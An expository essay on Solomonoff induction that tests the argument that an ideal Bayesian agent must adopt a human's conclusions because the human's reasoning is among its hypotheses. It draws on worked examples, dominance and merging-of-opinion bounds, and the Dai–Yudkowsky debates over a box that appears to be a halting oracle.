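# Whether an ideal Bayesian agent that includes a human's reasoning among its hypotheses should reach the human's conclusions

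## Solomonoff induction and the argument that the human is one of its hypotheses

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of observations. It considers every prediction method that a computer program could carry out, gives each a starting weight (more to those with shorter programs), and forecasts by taking the weighted average of their predictions. As observations come in, weight moves to the programs that forecast well. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think one can argue that it solves the problem of formalising inductive inference, which means stating exactly how to reason from what one has seen to what one has not. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is much more doubtful in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

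If a computer program could carry out a human's reasoning, that program is among the programs that Solomonoff induction averages over. Some people have inferred that an ideal reasoner who predicts by Solomonoff induction (the agent) must eventually draw the same conclusions as the human from the same evidence, at least where the human's forecasts have turned out well. This inference, called the shared-computation argument, grew out of exchanges between 2005 and 2010, mostly about a box that appears to solve a problem no program can solve.

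### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. Every hypothesis gives a probability to each possible observation. After an observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The reasoner's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts.

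Take a coin from a conjuror's drawer. It may be fair, it may be biased so as to land heads three times in four, or it may have heads on both sides. A reasoner who starts with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and then sees two heads followed by a tail, goes through these steps:

| Hypothesis | Probability of heads | Weight at the start | Weight after two heads | Weight after the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
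| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.640 |
| Biased coin | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.360 |
| Two-headed coin | 1 | 0.250 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Reasoner's forecast of heads | | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.590 |

After two heads the two-headed coin is in the lead, but the reasoner doesn't adopt it and forecast heads with certainty. The forecast is 0.811, because the other two hypotheses still count. The tail then wipes out the two-headed coin for good: it gave tails a probability of zero, and no later multiplication can bring a zero back. The same goes for a hypothesis that starts at zero. If the reasoner never considered a coin that lands tails nine times in ten, a thousand tails will not put it on the list. (They will just push all the weight onto whichever listed hypothesis does least badly.)

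### Computability and the halting problem

A function is computable if there is a finite program that takes any input, runs for a finite number of steps and returns the right output. The choice of programming language makes no difference, since any general-purpose language can simulate any other. For example, the function that returns the *n*th digit of pi for any given *n* is computable because one short program can produce any digit, even though the digits never end.

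A computable predictor is a program of this sort whose input is the observations so far and whose output is a probability for the next one. One example is Laplace's rule for coins. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss, so after two heads in two tosses the probability is 3/4. Weather models are also computable predictors, but they are much longer programs.

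Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text whether the program ever stops. A program could check each even number from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It either stops eventually or runs forever, but knowing which would mean knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since 1742. Running the program can confirm that it stops but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a billion years might stop later.

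Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine correctly, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. If such a program H existed, we could write a program D that contains a copy of H and applies it to D's own text, using a standard trick that lets programs reproduce their own text. D then loops forever if H returns "stops" and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

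The proof allows for a program that correctly determines whether each program on a particular finite list halts, since it could store the answers in a table. It rules out a single program that does this for all programs. A halting oracle, a device that could do so, would have to work by some means that no program can reproduce. As the commenter gjm points out in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a machine with unlimited computing power could determine which ordinary programs halt, but it could not do the same for machines of its own kind, for the same sort of reason.

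### The mixture of all computable predictors

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating with an enormous list. Sterkenburg sets it up for observations that come as a string of 0s and 1s. A predictor gives a probability to each next symbol, and by multiplying these probabilities along the way one gets the probability that it gave to the whole string *x*; write this as μᵢ(*x*) for predictor number *i*. With a starting weight *w*(*i*) for each predictor, the mixture is

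ξ(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) μᵢ(*x*),

and the agent's forecast that a 1 comes next is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), the mixture's probability for the string with a 1 added, divided by its probability for the string so far. This is the arithmetic of the coin table again. Dividing by ξ(*x*) does the rescaling.

The starting weights are the universal prior. In the usual version, a predictor whose program is *L* bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. Program lengths depend on the computer or language used to measure them, called the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter see the scheme as combining two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits what one has seen, and Ockham's preference for the simplest. Sterkenburg,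 discussing the same kind of construction, questions whether it gives Ockham's razor any real foundation.

Three predictors show how program length and predictive success trade off when the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. The second predicts strict alternation with certainty, and its program is ten bits longer, so it starts with 1/1024 of the coin-toss predictor's weight. Each correct prediction doubles its weight relative to the coin-toss predictor's. The two have equal weight after ten symbols, and the alternating predictor is ahead by 1024 to 1 after twenty. The third predicts alternation for exactly twenty symbols and 1s forever after, with a program fifteen bits longer than the alternating predictor's. Both predict the first twenty symbols perfectly, so the third still has only 1/32,768 of the alternating predictor's weight. Together,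 the three give a probability of about 0.9995 that the twenty-first symbol is 0. When the 0 comes, the third predictor's weight falls to zero.

The real mixture has infinitely many members and is not computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that generalises a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some program could forecast well, in the long run, on every sequence that a program can produce. We could then build a sequence by running this predictor at each step and choosing as the next symbol one to which it gives a probability of one half or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor's forecasts never converge to the right ones. Since no computable predictor does well on all computable sequences and the mixture does, the mixture is not computable.

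That leaves an odd asymmetry between the agent and the human. If human reasoning is computable, the human is on the agent's list, whereas the mixture of all computable predictors is not on its own list. (The standard modern definition, which Solomonoff's ideas owe to Leonid Levin, also lets in some programs that may never return an answer. Every computable predictor still has a positive weight in it, which is the part that the shared-computation argument needs.)

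So far the agent only forecasts. To act as well, it can choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to its forecasts. The standard formal version of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe as optimal inference combined with decision theory.

### Possible worlds or methods of prediction

Sterkenburg carefully distinguishes two ways to understand the agent's hypotheses. Much of the dispute comes from people switching between them.

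On the possible-worlds reading, each item on the list is a way the data might come about. The item that gives heads a probability of 0.75 is the hypothesis that the coin really has that bias, and its weight is the agent's confidence in that hypothesis. A theorem guarantees that if the observations come from one of the computable processes on the list, the agent's forecasts will, with probability 1, approach the true probabilities. The guarantee does not apply if the observations come from something else. It would therefore help to know that nature produces only computable sequences, but Sterkenburg calls that a stance which is hard to evaluate.

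The prediction-methods reading makes an assumption about forecasters instead of nature. Each item on the list is a procedure that somebody could follow, such as "always say 0.75", which one can follow whatever the coin is like. Nature may do things no program can do, but people who design forecasting procedures are plausibly limited to programs, so a list of all computable predictors includes every procedure they could design. The guarantee also changes. On any sequence, whatever produced it, the agent's total penalty for bad forecasts exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most a fixed amount (the property of dominance). Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction, which holds that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but perhaps one can show that it succeeds if any method does.

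The formula is the same on both readings, since any probability distribution over sequences yields a method of prediction, and any method yields a distribution by the multiplication described above. The readings differ in what a weight means. Suppose a woman forecasts rain when her knee aches, and has a theory about air pressure and joints to explain why this works. Her forecasting rule is on the agent's list. On the prediction-methods reading, the rule gains weight if it does well, meaning it has a larger share in the agent's next forecast. On the possible-worlds reading, the same item is a world where rain falls with exactly the probabilities she would announce. The physics of that world would be strange, but it is computable, so the world has a weight. On either reading, her theory about joints enters only through its effect on her forecasts.

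Writers on Solomonoff induction suggest different answers to whether its hypotheses are possible worlds or only tools for prediction. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* presents the method as a recipe for finding truth, which suggests possible worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter say that, for someone who only wants to make good decisions, the predictions matter and the models behind them are not important in themselves. They also use "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" for the same concept, so a reader could easily take their vocabulary to support either view.

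### How the argument arose

The possible-worlds reading came first. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, ran a mailing list whose members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. In *is induction unformalizable?*, a mailing-list email from July, Dai (2005) told a story about aliens who offer to sell humanity sealed boxes that they say are halting oracles. Scientists test a sample box and find nothing wrong with it, and many people are ready to buy. An artificial intelligence that guards the Earth against interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. Its designers gave it a universal prior, under which halting oracles have a probability of zero, so it attributes the sample's record to chance.

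Dai took the story to show that the universal prior doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction, because enough evidence could convince people about the box. He also thought that building the prior on a stronger kind of machine wouldn't help, because one can always describe a still stronger machine, which the new prior would rule out. He left open whether induction can't be formalised, the right formalism hadn't been found yet, or the intuition was wrong.

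The reply that started the shared-computation argument came four years later, in May 2009. That month, Dai (2009) opened a thread on the One Logic discussion group with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a response to Abram Demski. Demski had objected that Solomonoff's method assumes a computable universe, when an uncomputable one is at least conceivable. Dai agreed, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, did not. He answered on 28 May that the method is meant to beat any computable probability distribution that anyone could put over the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. If your reasoning about the universe is computable, he argued, even when it concerns things you take to be uncomputable, then "your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction".

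This argument uses the prediction-methods reading to answer an objection that presupposes the other reading. Dai found it interesting and accepted much of it. He wrote the next day that a computable human could not beat the universal prior in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics did not seem to give the human any advantage. But he wondered about a human who used uncomputable physics to extend his own thinking. By June he was proposing games in which he claimed a simple strategy would outdo the agent without limit. Yudkowsky disputed that the first game was a fair test, and the two never reached agreement in the thread.

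Yudkowsky's 2009 claim was about how well the mixture forecasts. The step from forecasts to the agent's beliefs came in the comments on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), a post on the community blog LessWrong. Dai's post was about why humans can do philosophy at all. One of his examples of a mind that can't was a Bayesian agent with a universal prior, which he thought could never realise that its prior was wrong.

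One commenter summarized the resulting discussion as an argument with three premises. The first is that a human brain implements a computable algorithm. The second is that a human can update on evidence and become convinced that a halting oracle exists. The third is that, when a real oracle supplies the evidence, the algorithm that makes this human's predictions ends up with more weight than one that rules out an uncomputable universe from the start. The commenter was not sure of the third premise, but concluded that if all three hold, an agent with a universal prior can become convinced that the universe contains a halting oracle.

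Another participant in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread rejected the last step, arguing that the story ends with a human who thinks they have seen a halting oracle and an agent who thinks it has seen a very improbable event that involved no oracle. A defender answered that the agent computes the weight of every algorithm, including the one the human implements. That algorithm has the most weight after updating, so the agent draws the human's conclusion. One objection was that computing an algorithm's output is not the same as believing it, since the agent might predict perfectly what the human will say and still hold that the human is mistaken. The reply was that the agent has no opinion separate from its forecast, which is the weighted mixture of the algorithms' outputs. Any algorithm that was certain the box would err on some trial falls to zero weight when the box answers correctly.

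Dai's original complaint came up again in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue. The commenter CronoDAS called halting oracles a blind spot of Solomonoff induction and added that every computable prediction algorithm is equally unable to predict such an oracle's output.

### The five premises

Written out in full, with the steps that the comments left implicit, the shared-computation argument has five premises.

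1. The human's reasoning is computable. There is a program that takes the observations so far and returns the forecasts this particular human would give. This program is the human predictor.
2. The agent gives every computable predictor some weight. The human predictor therefore starts with a weight above zero, however small.
3. Updating moves weight to whatever predicted best.
4. On the evidence in question, the human predicted best.
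5. To give the human predictor nearly all the weight is to draw the human's conclusion.

If all five premises hold, the agent draws the human's conclusion. In the case that started the dispute, the evidence is a long run of correct answers from the box, and the conclusion is that the box is a halting oracle. The premises aren't specific to boxes, so the argument has the same form for a person who has worked out a scientific theory, or one who has come to think that the universal prior is a mistake.

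Yudkowsky's 2009 reply amounts to premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is Bayesian updating applied to the mixture. Premise 4 is about a particular human and a particular sequence of evidence, so it may hold in one case and fail in another. The commenter who had doubts in 2010 doubted this premise. Premise 5 is the only one that mentions a conclusion rather than a forecast, and the objectors in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread held firm against it.

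The argument can also be run in reverse. The defender in that thread added that, given all this, it was hard to see how a human who tried to reason by Bayesian inference could ever become convinced of a halting oracle. Someone who is more confident that the agent can't believe in the oracle than that the human can will take the five premises as a reason to doubt that the human can.

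## A human forecaster inside the mixture

Premises 3 and 4 of the shared-computation argument are about how the weight shifts as observations come in, and whether it shifts to the human. Arithmetic is enough to test both, starting with the dominance property, which bounds how much worse the agent can do than the human.

### How much worse than the human the agent can do

Write *h* for the human predictor, *w* for its starting weight, and *h*(*x*) for the probability it gave to the whole string of observations *x*. The mixture's probability for *x* is a sum with one term per predictor, and no term is negative. One of the terms is *w* times *h*(*x*), so the whole sum is at least that large:

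ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* · *h*(*x*).

Rathmanner and Hutter call this trivial to see, and it is. To turn it into a claim about forecasting, score each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 0.8 pays 0.22, and one who gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. Probabilities multiply along the string, so these penalties add up. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

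−ln ξ(*x*) ≤ −ln *h*(*x*) + ln(1/*w*).

The agent's total log loss is therefore at most the human's plus ln(1/*w*), on every string of every length.

The derivation holds whether the observations come from a coin, a computable universe or a device that does what no program can do. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* makes no structural assumptions about the predictors in its mixture, so the human forecaster can be moody or superstitious. Yudkowsky gave essentially this argument on 11 June 2009, in a thread that Dai had opened. In a comment in another exchange, *A halting oracle is usually said to output 1s or 0s*, he noted that Solomonoff induction in its mixture form "makes no mention of the truth of its models". Dai thought the log-loss argument was right, but had one reservation about people who state their probabilities in a notation that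 no program can evaluate, such as one divided by some uncomputably large number. He worried about what such a person could gain by acting on the belief. The bound still covers the human predictor, because that predictor always returns a forecast that a program can compute.

The bound leaves it open whether the agent comes to agree with the human. The agent may do better than she does, and differ from her for that reason. It may also do exactly as well and still differ forever. Suppose the mixture has only two members, with equal weights: a woman who always gives 0.6 to a 1 and a man who always gives 0.4. The observations run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over each pair of observations both of them multiply their running probability by 0.24, so neither gains on the other. The agent's forecast goes back and forth between 0.50 and 0.52 while hers stays at 0.60. After every even number of observations,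 her total log loss and the agent's are identical. (In the full mixture, a predictor of strict alternation would soon leave all three behind.)

So premise 3 needs more careful wording. The ratio of two predictors' weights is the ratio of their starting weights times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. For the human to end up with nearly all the weight, the probability she gave to the data has to keep growing relative to the probabilities her rivals gave it.

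The human's current weight is *w* · *h*(*x*)/ξ(*x*), so the agent's total log loss minus hers equals the logarithm of her current weight divided by her starting weight. The agent's loss therefore exceeds hers only when her weight has risen above its starting value, and the gap grows as her weight does. It reaches its maximum, ln(1/*w*), if her weight reaches 1.

### A device whose answers keep proving correct

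Suppose a device answers yes-or-no questions, and someone records only whether each answer is right. The agent's list has three predictors. The first gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being right and starts with weight 0.9. The human predictor gives 0.8 and starts with weight 0.0999. A more confident predictor gives 0.99 and starts with weight 0.0001. The device then answers every question correctly.

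| Right answers so far | Coin-flip predictor's weight | Human predictor's weight | Confident predictor's weight | Agent's forecast that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.461 | 0.537 | 0.002 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.779 |
| 14 | 0.012 | 0.969 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.933 | 0.066 | 0.812 |
| 33 | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.901 |
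| 60 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

Each right answer multiplies the human's weight relative to the coin-flip predictor's by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Her weight starts at about one ninth of the coin-flip predictor's, and 1.6 to the fifth power is about 10.5, so she overtakes it after five right answers in a row. Each right answer also multiplies the confident predictor's weight relative to hers by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. Its weight starts at 1/999 of hers, so it needs 33 right answers in a row to overtake her.

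Premise 4 holds only temporarily. After fourteen answers, the human predictor has 97 per cent of the weight and the agent's forecast matches hers to three decimal places, which would seem to vindicate the shared-computation argument. But the device keeps being right more often than she predicts, and the weight shifts to another hypothesis on the list that gave this a higher probability.

The log losses follow the same pattern. After fourteen answers, the agent's total loss is 2.27 higher than the human's, just under the bound of 2.30. From the 43rd answer onward, the agent's total is lower than hers, and after sixty answers it is 9.8 compared with her 13.4.

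This is arguably unfair to the human, since hardly anyone would still be at 0.8 after sixty right answers in a row. A fairer comparison uses a woman with the same starting weight who follows Laplace's rule. She gives the first right answer a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, then 3/4, and so on, so the product over *n* right answers is 1/(*n* + 1). She overtakes the coin-flip predictor after six answers instead of five, and the confident predictor never overtakes her. Its weight reaches about 4 per cent of hers after about a hundred answers, then falls relative to hers because it keeps assigning a one per cent chance of error after her own estimate has dropped below that. Whether the human keeps learning from the record therefore matters a great deal for premise 4.

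(Even this woman loses the lead if the list includes a predictor that is certain every answer will be right. That predictor has lost nothing, while she has lost ln(*n* + 1), so it eventually outweighs her whatever the starting weights. The agent's forecasts still agree with hers more and more closely, because both approach 1. It ends up agreeing with her while giving her almost no weight.)

Suppose the original three predictors face a device that errs half the time, with right and wrong answers alternating. Over each pair of answers, the coin-flip predictor's running probability is multiplied by 0.25, the human's by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the confident predictor's by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The agent's forecast rises to 0.545 after the first right answer, then falls back, and is 0.500 after twenty answers. By then the human's weight has fallen from a tenth to about a thousandth, and her total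 log loss is 18.3, compared with the agent's 14.0. Her reasoning is still among the agent's hypotheses and is as computable as before, but the agent has no reason to follow it because it has predicted poorly.

### When the human should expect agreement

The agent does come to agree with the human if the data are distributed as her predictor forecasts. For example, when the predictor gives an outcome probability 0.8, the outcome's true probability must be 0.8, given everything that has happened so far.

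To see why, define the divergence between the two forecasts at step *t* as

*d*ₜ = Σₐ *h*(*a* | past) · ln[*h*(*a* | past)/ξ(*a* | past)],

where *a* runs over the possible next observations. This is how much more log loss than the human the agent should expect on the next observation, averaging by the human's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts are the same. Now add up the steps. A sum of logarithms of ratios is the logarithm of their product, and the product of the one-step ratios is just the ratio for the whole string. If the data follow *h*, the expected total is therefore

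E[*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ] = E[ln(*h*(*x*)/ξ(*x*))] ≤ ln(1/*w*),

with dominance supplying the last step. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* derives it by the same short chain of equalities. The bound doesn't depend on *n*. Over an infinite future, infinitely many non-negative terms have a finite expected sum, so they must shrink to zero.

In the example, ln(1/*w*) is 2.30. The initial forecasts of 0.8 and 0.53 have a divergence of 0.158, so the human should expect at most about fourteen disagreements of that size in total. By the result in that paper, the expected number of steps at which the forecasts differ by more than ε is at most *c*/ε², where *c* is the expected sum of the squared differences. For yes-or-no forecasts, the squared difference is at most half the divergence, so *c* is at most 1.15, and the human should expect to differ from the agent by more than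 ten percentage points on no more than about 115 forecasts.

That bound is loose. If a device gets 16 of its first 20 answers right, the agent's forecast is already 0.75, and with 32 right out of 40 it is 0.799. The confident predictor soon has negligible weight, because each error reduces its weight relative to the human's by a factor of twenty.

These bounds hold on average, and the divergence can exceed them on an unlucky run of data. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total divergence is at most ln(1/*w*)/δ, and then improves on this bound. The paper also shows that, after some data are in, the expected remaining divergence is at most the logarithm of one over the human's *current* weight.

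In the table, the human has 97 per cent of the weight after fourteen right answers, so if she still stands by her 0.8, she should expect a total future divergence of no more than 0.03. The agent would give the confident predictor more weight than the human only if the device also got the next nineteen answers right, and she gives that a probability of 1.4 per cent.

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result of this kind. Under one condition, two people who start with different opinions and watch the same data will come to agree about the entire future, not just the next observation. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof. If the two opinions are *Q* and *P*, the condition is that every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q* (*Q* is "absolutely continuous" with respect to *P*). The distance between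 the opinions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event about the future. If the condition holds, this distance goes to zero as the data accumulate, with probability 1 according to *Q*.

Let *Q* be the human and *P* the agent. By dominance, any event to which the mixture gives probability zero must also get zero from every predictor in it, so the absolute continuity condition holds automatically. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for this kind of merging. Without it, the distance between two predictors can start at 1, the maximum, and stay there. This happens with the stubborn human and the coin-flip predictor, because she is certain that the device will be right 80 per cent of the time in the long run, while the predictor gives probability 1 to a long-run rate of 50 per cent.

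Opinions about the whole future can take much longer to merge than forecasts of the next observation. QuantEcon simulates two forecasters watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts with a forecast of 0.11 for heads and the other with 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. The distance between their opinions about the whole future has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, because they can still disagree about whether the long-run share of heads is above or below 64 per cent.

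The human satisfies the condition with respect to the agent, but the agent needn't satisfy it with respect to her, so only she must expect their forecasts to converge. Before the device has answered anything, she gives probability 1 to the agent's forecasts converging to her 0.8. The agent gives that a probability of about 0.1, because it thinks it nine times more likely that the answers are coin flips than that she is right, and if they are coin flips its forecasts will converge to 0.5. They disagree even though neither has made a mistake. I think this partly explains the appeal of the shared-computation argument, because a person who trusts her own forecasts should expect an agent that includes her reasoning among its hypotheses to end up agreeing with her.

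Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, makes the related complaint that the theorem, read in the Bayesian way, shows only that one of the two forecasters believes their forecasts will converge. His own version makes no assumption about where the data come from. He adds a sceptic who has one unit of play money to bet against each forecaster at that forecaster's own odds, and who may never go into debt. The sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge or his winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. Vovk takes unlimited winnings to discredit that forecaster.

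Dominance gives a stronger result when the two forecasters are the agent and the human. The mixture gives every string at least *w* times the probability that the human gives it. So for any betting strategy that makes unlimited money from the agent, there is one that makes at least *w* times as much from the human, which is also unlimited. If the two disagree forever, then, the human is discredited, whether or not the agent is too. With the perfect device, for example, a sceptic who keeps staking everything on a right answer at the human's odds multiplies his money by 1.25 each time, and has nearly 1,600 times his original stake after 33 answers.

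This version of premise 4 is better because the human no longer has to beat every rival. If no sceptic can make unlimited money from her forecasts, the agent's forecasts will converge to hers. However, the sceptic's strategy in the general case uses the agent's forecasts, which no program can compute, so her forecasts might fail such a test without anyone being able to run it.

### The size of the constant

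All of these results contain ln(1/*w*). In the example, this term was small because the human had a tenth of the starting weight. Under the universal prior, each bit of program halves the weight, so the term is about 0.69 times the program's length in bits. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for a particular person's forecasts is. If it is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, her starting weight is one divided by a number with about 300 million digits.

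Rathmanner and Hutter point out that starting weights stop mattering in the long run but can matter a lot in the short run. Here they would matter for decades or longer. To catch up with a coin-flip predictor whose program is only a few bits long, the human has to outpredict it by a billion bits, and she gains one bit each time she correctly forecasts, with certainty, an event like a coin flip. Making one such forecast per second nonstop, she needs almost 32 years, and at one per minute she needs about 1,900.

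Her serious competitors are programs that learn from data, rather than the coin-flip predictor. Such programs can be quite short, as Laplace's rule is, and they will learn much of what she learns, so her lead over the best of them grows far more slowly than her lead over a coin. The bounds therefore allow the human predictor to have negligible weight for her entire life. The expected-divergence result also helps little on this timescale, because its constant of 693 million allows over four billion disagreements as large as the one between 0.8 and 0.53.

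The agent might still forecast well and agree with her about nearly everything, as it came to agree with the woman who used Laplace's rule, because short programs had learned the same things from the same evidence. But then the agreement would not depend on her being on the list, and the shared-computation argument would not explain it.

One reply is that the program could compute the human's brain instead of storing it. It could contain the laws of physics and a simple initial state, simulate the universe from there, find the human in it and output her forecasts. If the laws are simple, the program doesn't need most of the billion bits.

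Locating the human forecaster takes surprisingly few bits if the laws of physics are deterministic and the program can use coordinates. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so specifying one cubic metre takes about 268 bits and specifying one second takes another 59.

If the laws involve real randomness, the program has to be longer, because running the laws alone doesn't produce this particular woman. The program also has to specify the outcomes that led to her. Each fifty-fifty event that affected how her brain is wired or what she remembers adds a bit. (If the laws produce all the outcomes side by side, the program has to specify which branch she is in, which takes the same number of bits.) I don't see how to estimate the total. It could be modest, or it could offset much of the reduction in length that came from using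 physical laws.

The program must also turn the state of her neurons into a probability for the next observation. Her prediction has to be based on the agent's observations, but she sees only what is in the simulated world, so the program needs some way of feeding those observations to her senses.

Suppose all that comes to a few thousand bits. Her weight is then far larger than before, but the same trick also greatly raises the weight of a competitor. This competitor is a program that also simulates physics, but it finds the agent's own sensors instead of the human and forecasts what they will register. It needs no method for reading her mind or showing her evidence, so it is probably shorter. It also has the exact laws, which she doesn't, so it should forecast at least as well as she does as long as the observations obey those laws. She can overtake it only if something in the world departs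 from the simulated physics and she notices. A box that really solved the halting problem would be such a case, because no program could simulate it.

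## A box that appears to solve the halting problem

In Dai's 2005 story about the aliens, a sample box answers one question an hour about whether a given program ever stops. The aliens won't let anyone open the box, and its record is the only evidence people have. Many come to believe it is a halting oracle, while the artificial intelligence that guards the Earth attributes the whole record to chance.

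If the aliens are honest, the people in the story have reached a true conclusion that the agent apparently can't. But premise 5 of the shared-computation argument implies that the agent can reach it if the human predictor ends up with nearly all the weight.

### What has a probability of zero

Suppose the scientists ask about every program in a fixed order, so that the box's answers form an endless string. The agent gives the complete string of right answers a probability of zero. No program can produce that string, so every computable predictor either rules out a right answer at some point or remains so uncertain that the probability it gives to the answers so far shrinks toward zero.

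But the scientists only see a finite part of the string. Every finite part has a positive probability, because some program stores exactly those answers in a table. One participant in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread repeatedly argued that the agent can always update on its evidence because that evidence is always finite.

The agent wouldn't attribute the box's record to chance, either. One predictor it could consider treats the box's answers as coin flips. Another, the checking predictor, runs each program for a long time, searches for a proof that it never stops, and predicts that the box will agree with whatever it finds. If the scientists only ask questions that they can settle themselves, a thorough enough checking predictor gets every answer right. Each right answer doubles its weight relative to the coin-flip predictor. If its program is 1,000 bits longer, the two have equal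 weight after 1,000 answers, which takes six weeks at one an hour. One more day of right answers puts the checking predictor ahead by almost 17 million to one, so the artificial intelligence in the story has misapplied its own prior.

The agent also does well on questions that nobody can settle. Take the first million programs in the scientists' order, and let *k* be the number of them that stop. A program with *k* written into it can run all million side by side until *k* of them have stopped. The rest will never stop. The program needs to store only *k*, which takes 20 bits, rather than a table of a million answers. If the rest of this program takes 1,000 bits, then by dominance the agent's total log loss over the million answers is at most 1,020 × 0.693, or about 707.

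Suppose a woman is certain that the box is an oracle but can't predict its answer for one program in fifty. If she assigns 50 per cent to each possible answer for those programs, she loses nearly 14,000. Doubling the number of programs adds only about one bit to the agent's limit, but it doubles her loss if the share of hard questions stays the same. So the agent can forecast an oracle's answers better than someone who believes the box is an oracle, even though none of the agent's hypotheses is that the box is one.

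### The exchange of 2010

A critic in the *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thread repeated Dai's charge that if the universe contains halting oracles, a superintelligence with a universal prior will never believe it, no matter how many hard mathematical problems the box solves, while a human would be convinced fairly quickly.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent's forecasts about the box, and anything else its answers bear on, will be as good as any human's. He wrote, "After all, the human is in there somewhere." In effect, he was asking the critic to switch from the possible-worlds reading to the prediction-methods reading.

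The objection that the agent can predict a human without agreeing with her came up here too. The answer was that if this human were the only hypothesis the agent had left, it would make the same predictions as she does. I don't think the objection and the answer conflicted, because they were about different programs.

If a woman watches the box and comments on it after every answer, her comments are among the agent's observations, so the agent has to forecast them. Some programs on its list do this by simulating how she talks. After fifty comments, the agent might be 99 per cent sure that she is about to call the box an oracle but only 80 per cent sure that the box's next answer will be right, in which case it would predict her claim while disagreeing with it.

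The human predictor in premise 1 forecasts the box's next answer rather than the human's next comment. If it has 97 per cent of the weight, her forecast makes up 97 per cent of the agent's, and any doubt about her has to come from the hypotheses with the other 3 per cent.

Whether the agent should put her success down to luck depends on its prior odds. If she gave each of 100 right answers a probability of 0.99, she gave the whole run a probability of 0.37. Coin flips would produce the same run with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Luck is therefore the better explanation only if the agent's prior odds against her were more than 4 × 10²⁹ to one. They could easily be that high if her program is a billion bits long, and then the objector is right that the agent doesn't reach her conclusion. But the agent doesn't conclude that she was lucky either, because by then much shorter programs that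 also expected right answers have most of the probability.

The critic spent two days working through Yudkowsky's reply, then withdrew the charge and apologized for defending an incorrect position. Dai still disagreed. Yudkowsky had conceded to him that someone who represents the world in a logical language might make better *decisions* in a universe with uncomputable physics, though not better predictions of what they would experience. Dai answered that a human could also give a better probability to the statement that the box is a halting oracle, which he noted technically isn't a prediction of sensory experience.

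Abram Demski had wanted something similar a year earlier, in the thread that Dai opened on the One Logic group. He accepted that no prior that people could approximate would forecast decisively better than Solomonoff's, but he still hoped for one with other desirable properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle when there is enough evidence for one.

### Trusting the box and believing that it is an oracle

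The agent can learn to rely on the box. Suppose that in each round it observes a question, the box's answer, and then the result of an independent check. A short program could treat the answer as a coin flip and then predict that the check will agree with it. Suppose this program, the trusting predictor, is 40 bits longer than one that treats both the answer and the check as coin flips. After 60 checks that agree with the box, the agent favors the trusting predictor by about a million to one.

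From then on, if the box answers that a program stops, the agent expects anyone who runs that program for long enough to see it stop. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* describes the agent as acting like a machine with an oracle toward the uncomputable parts of its environment, "but only after seeing them". For most practical purposes, this amounts to believing the aliens. A participant in the 2010 thread thought the problem would disappear once someone defined "believe", because the agent would quickly learn to trust the box.

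(The agent doesn't need the human for any of this. The trusting predictor is a few dozen bits of bookkeeping and contains nobody's reasoning.)

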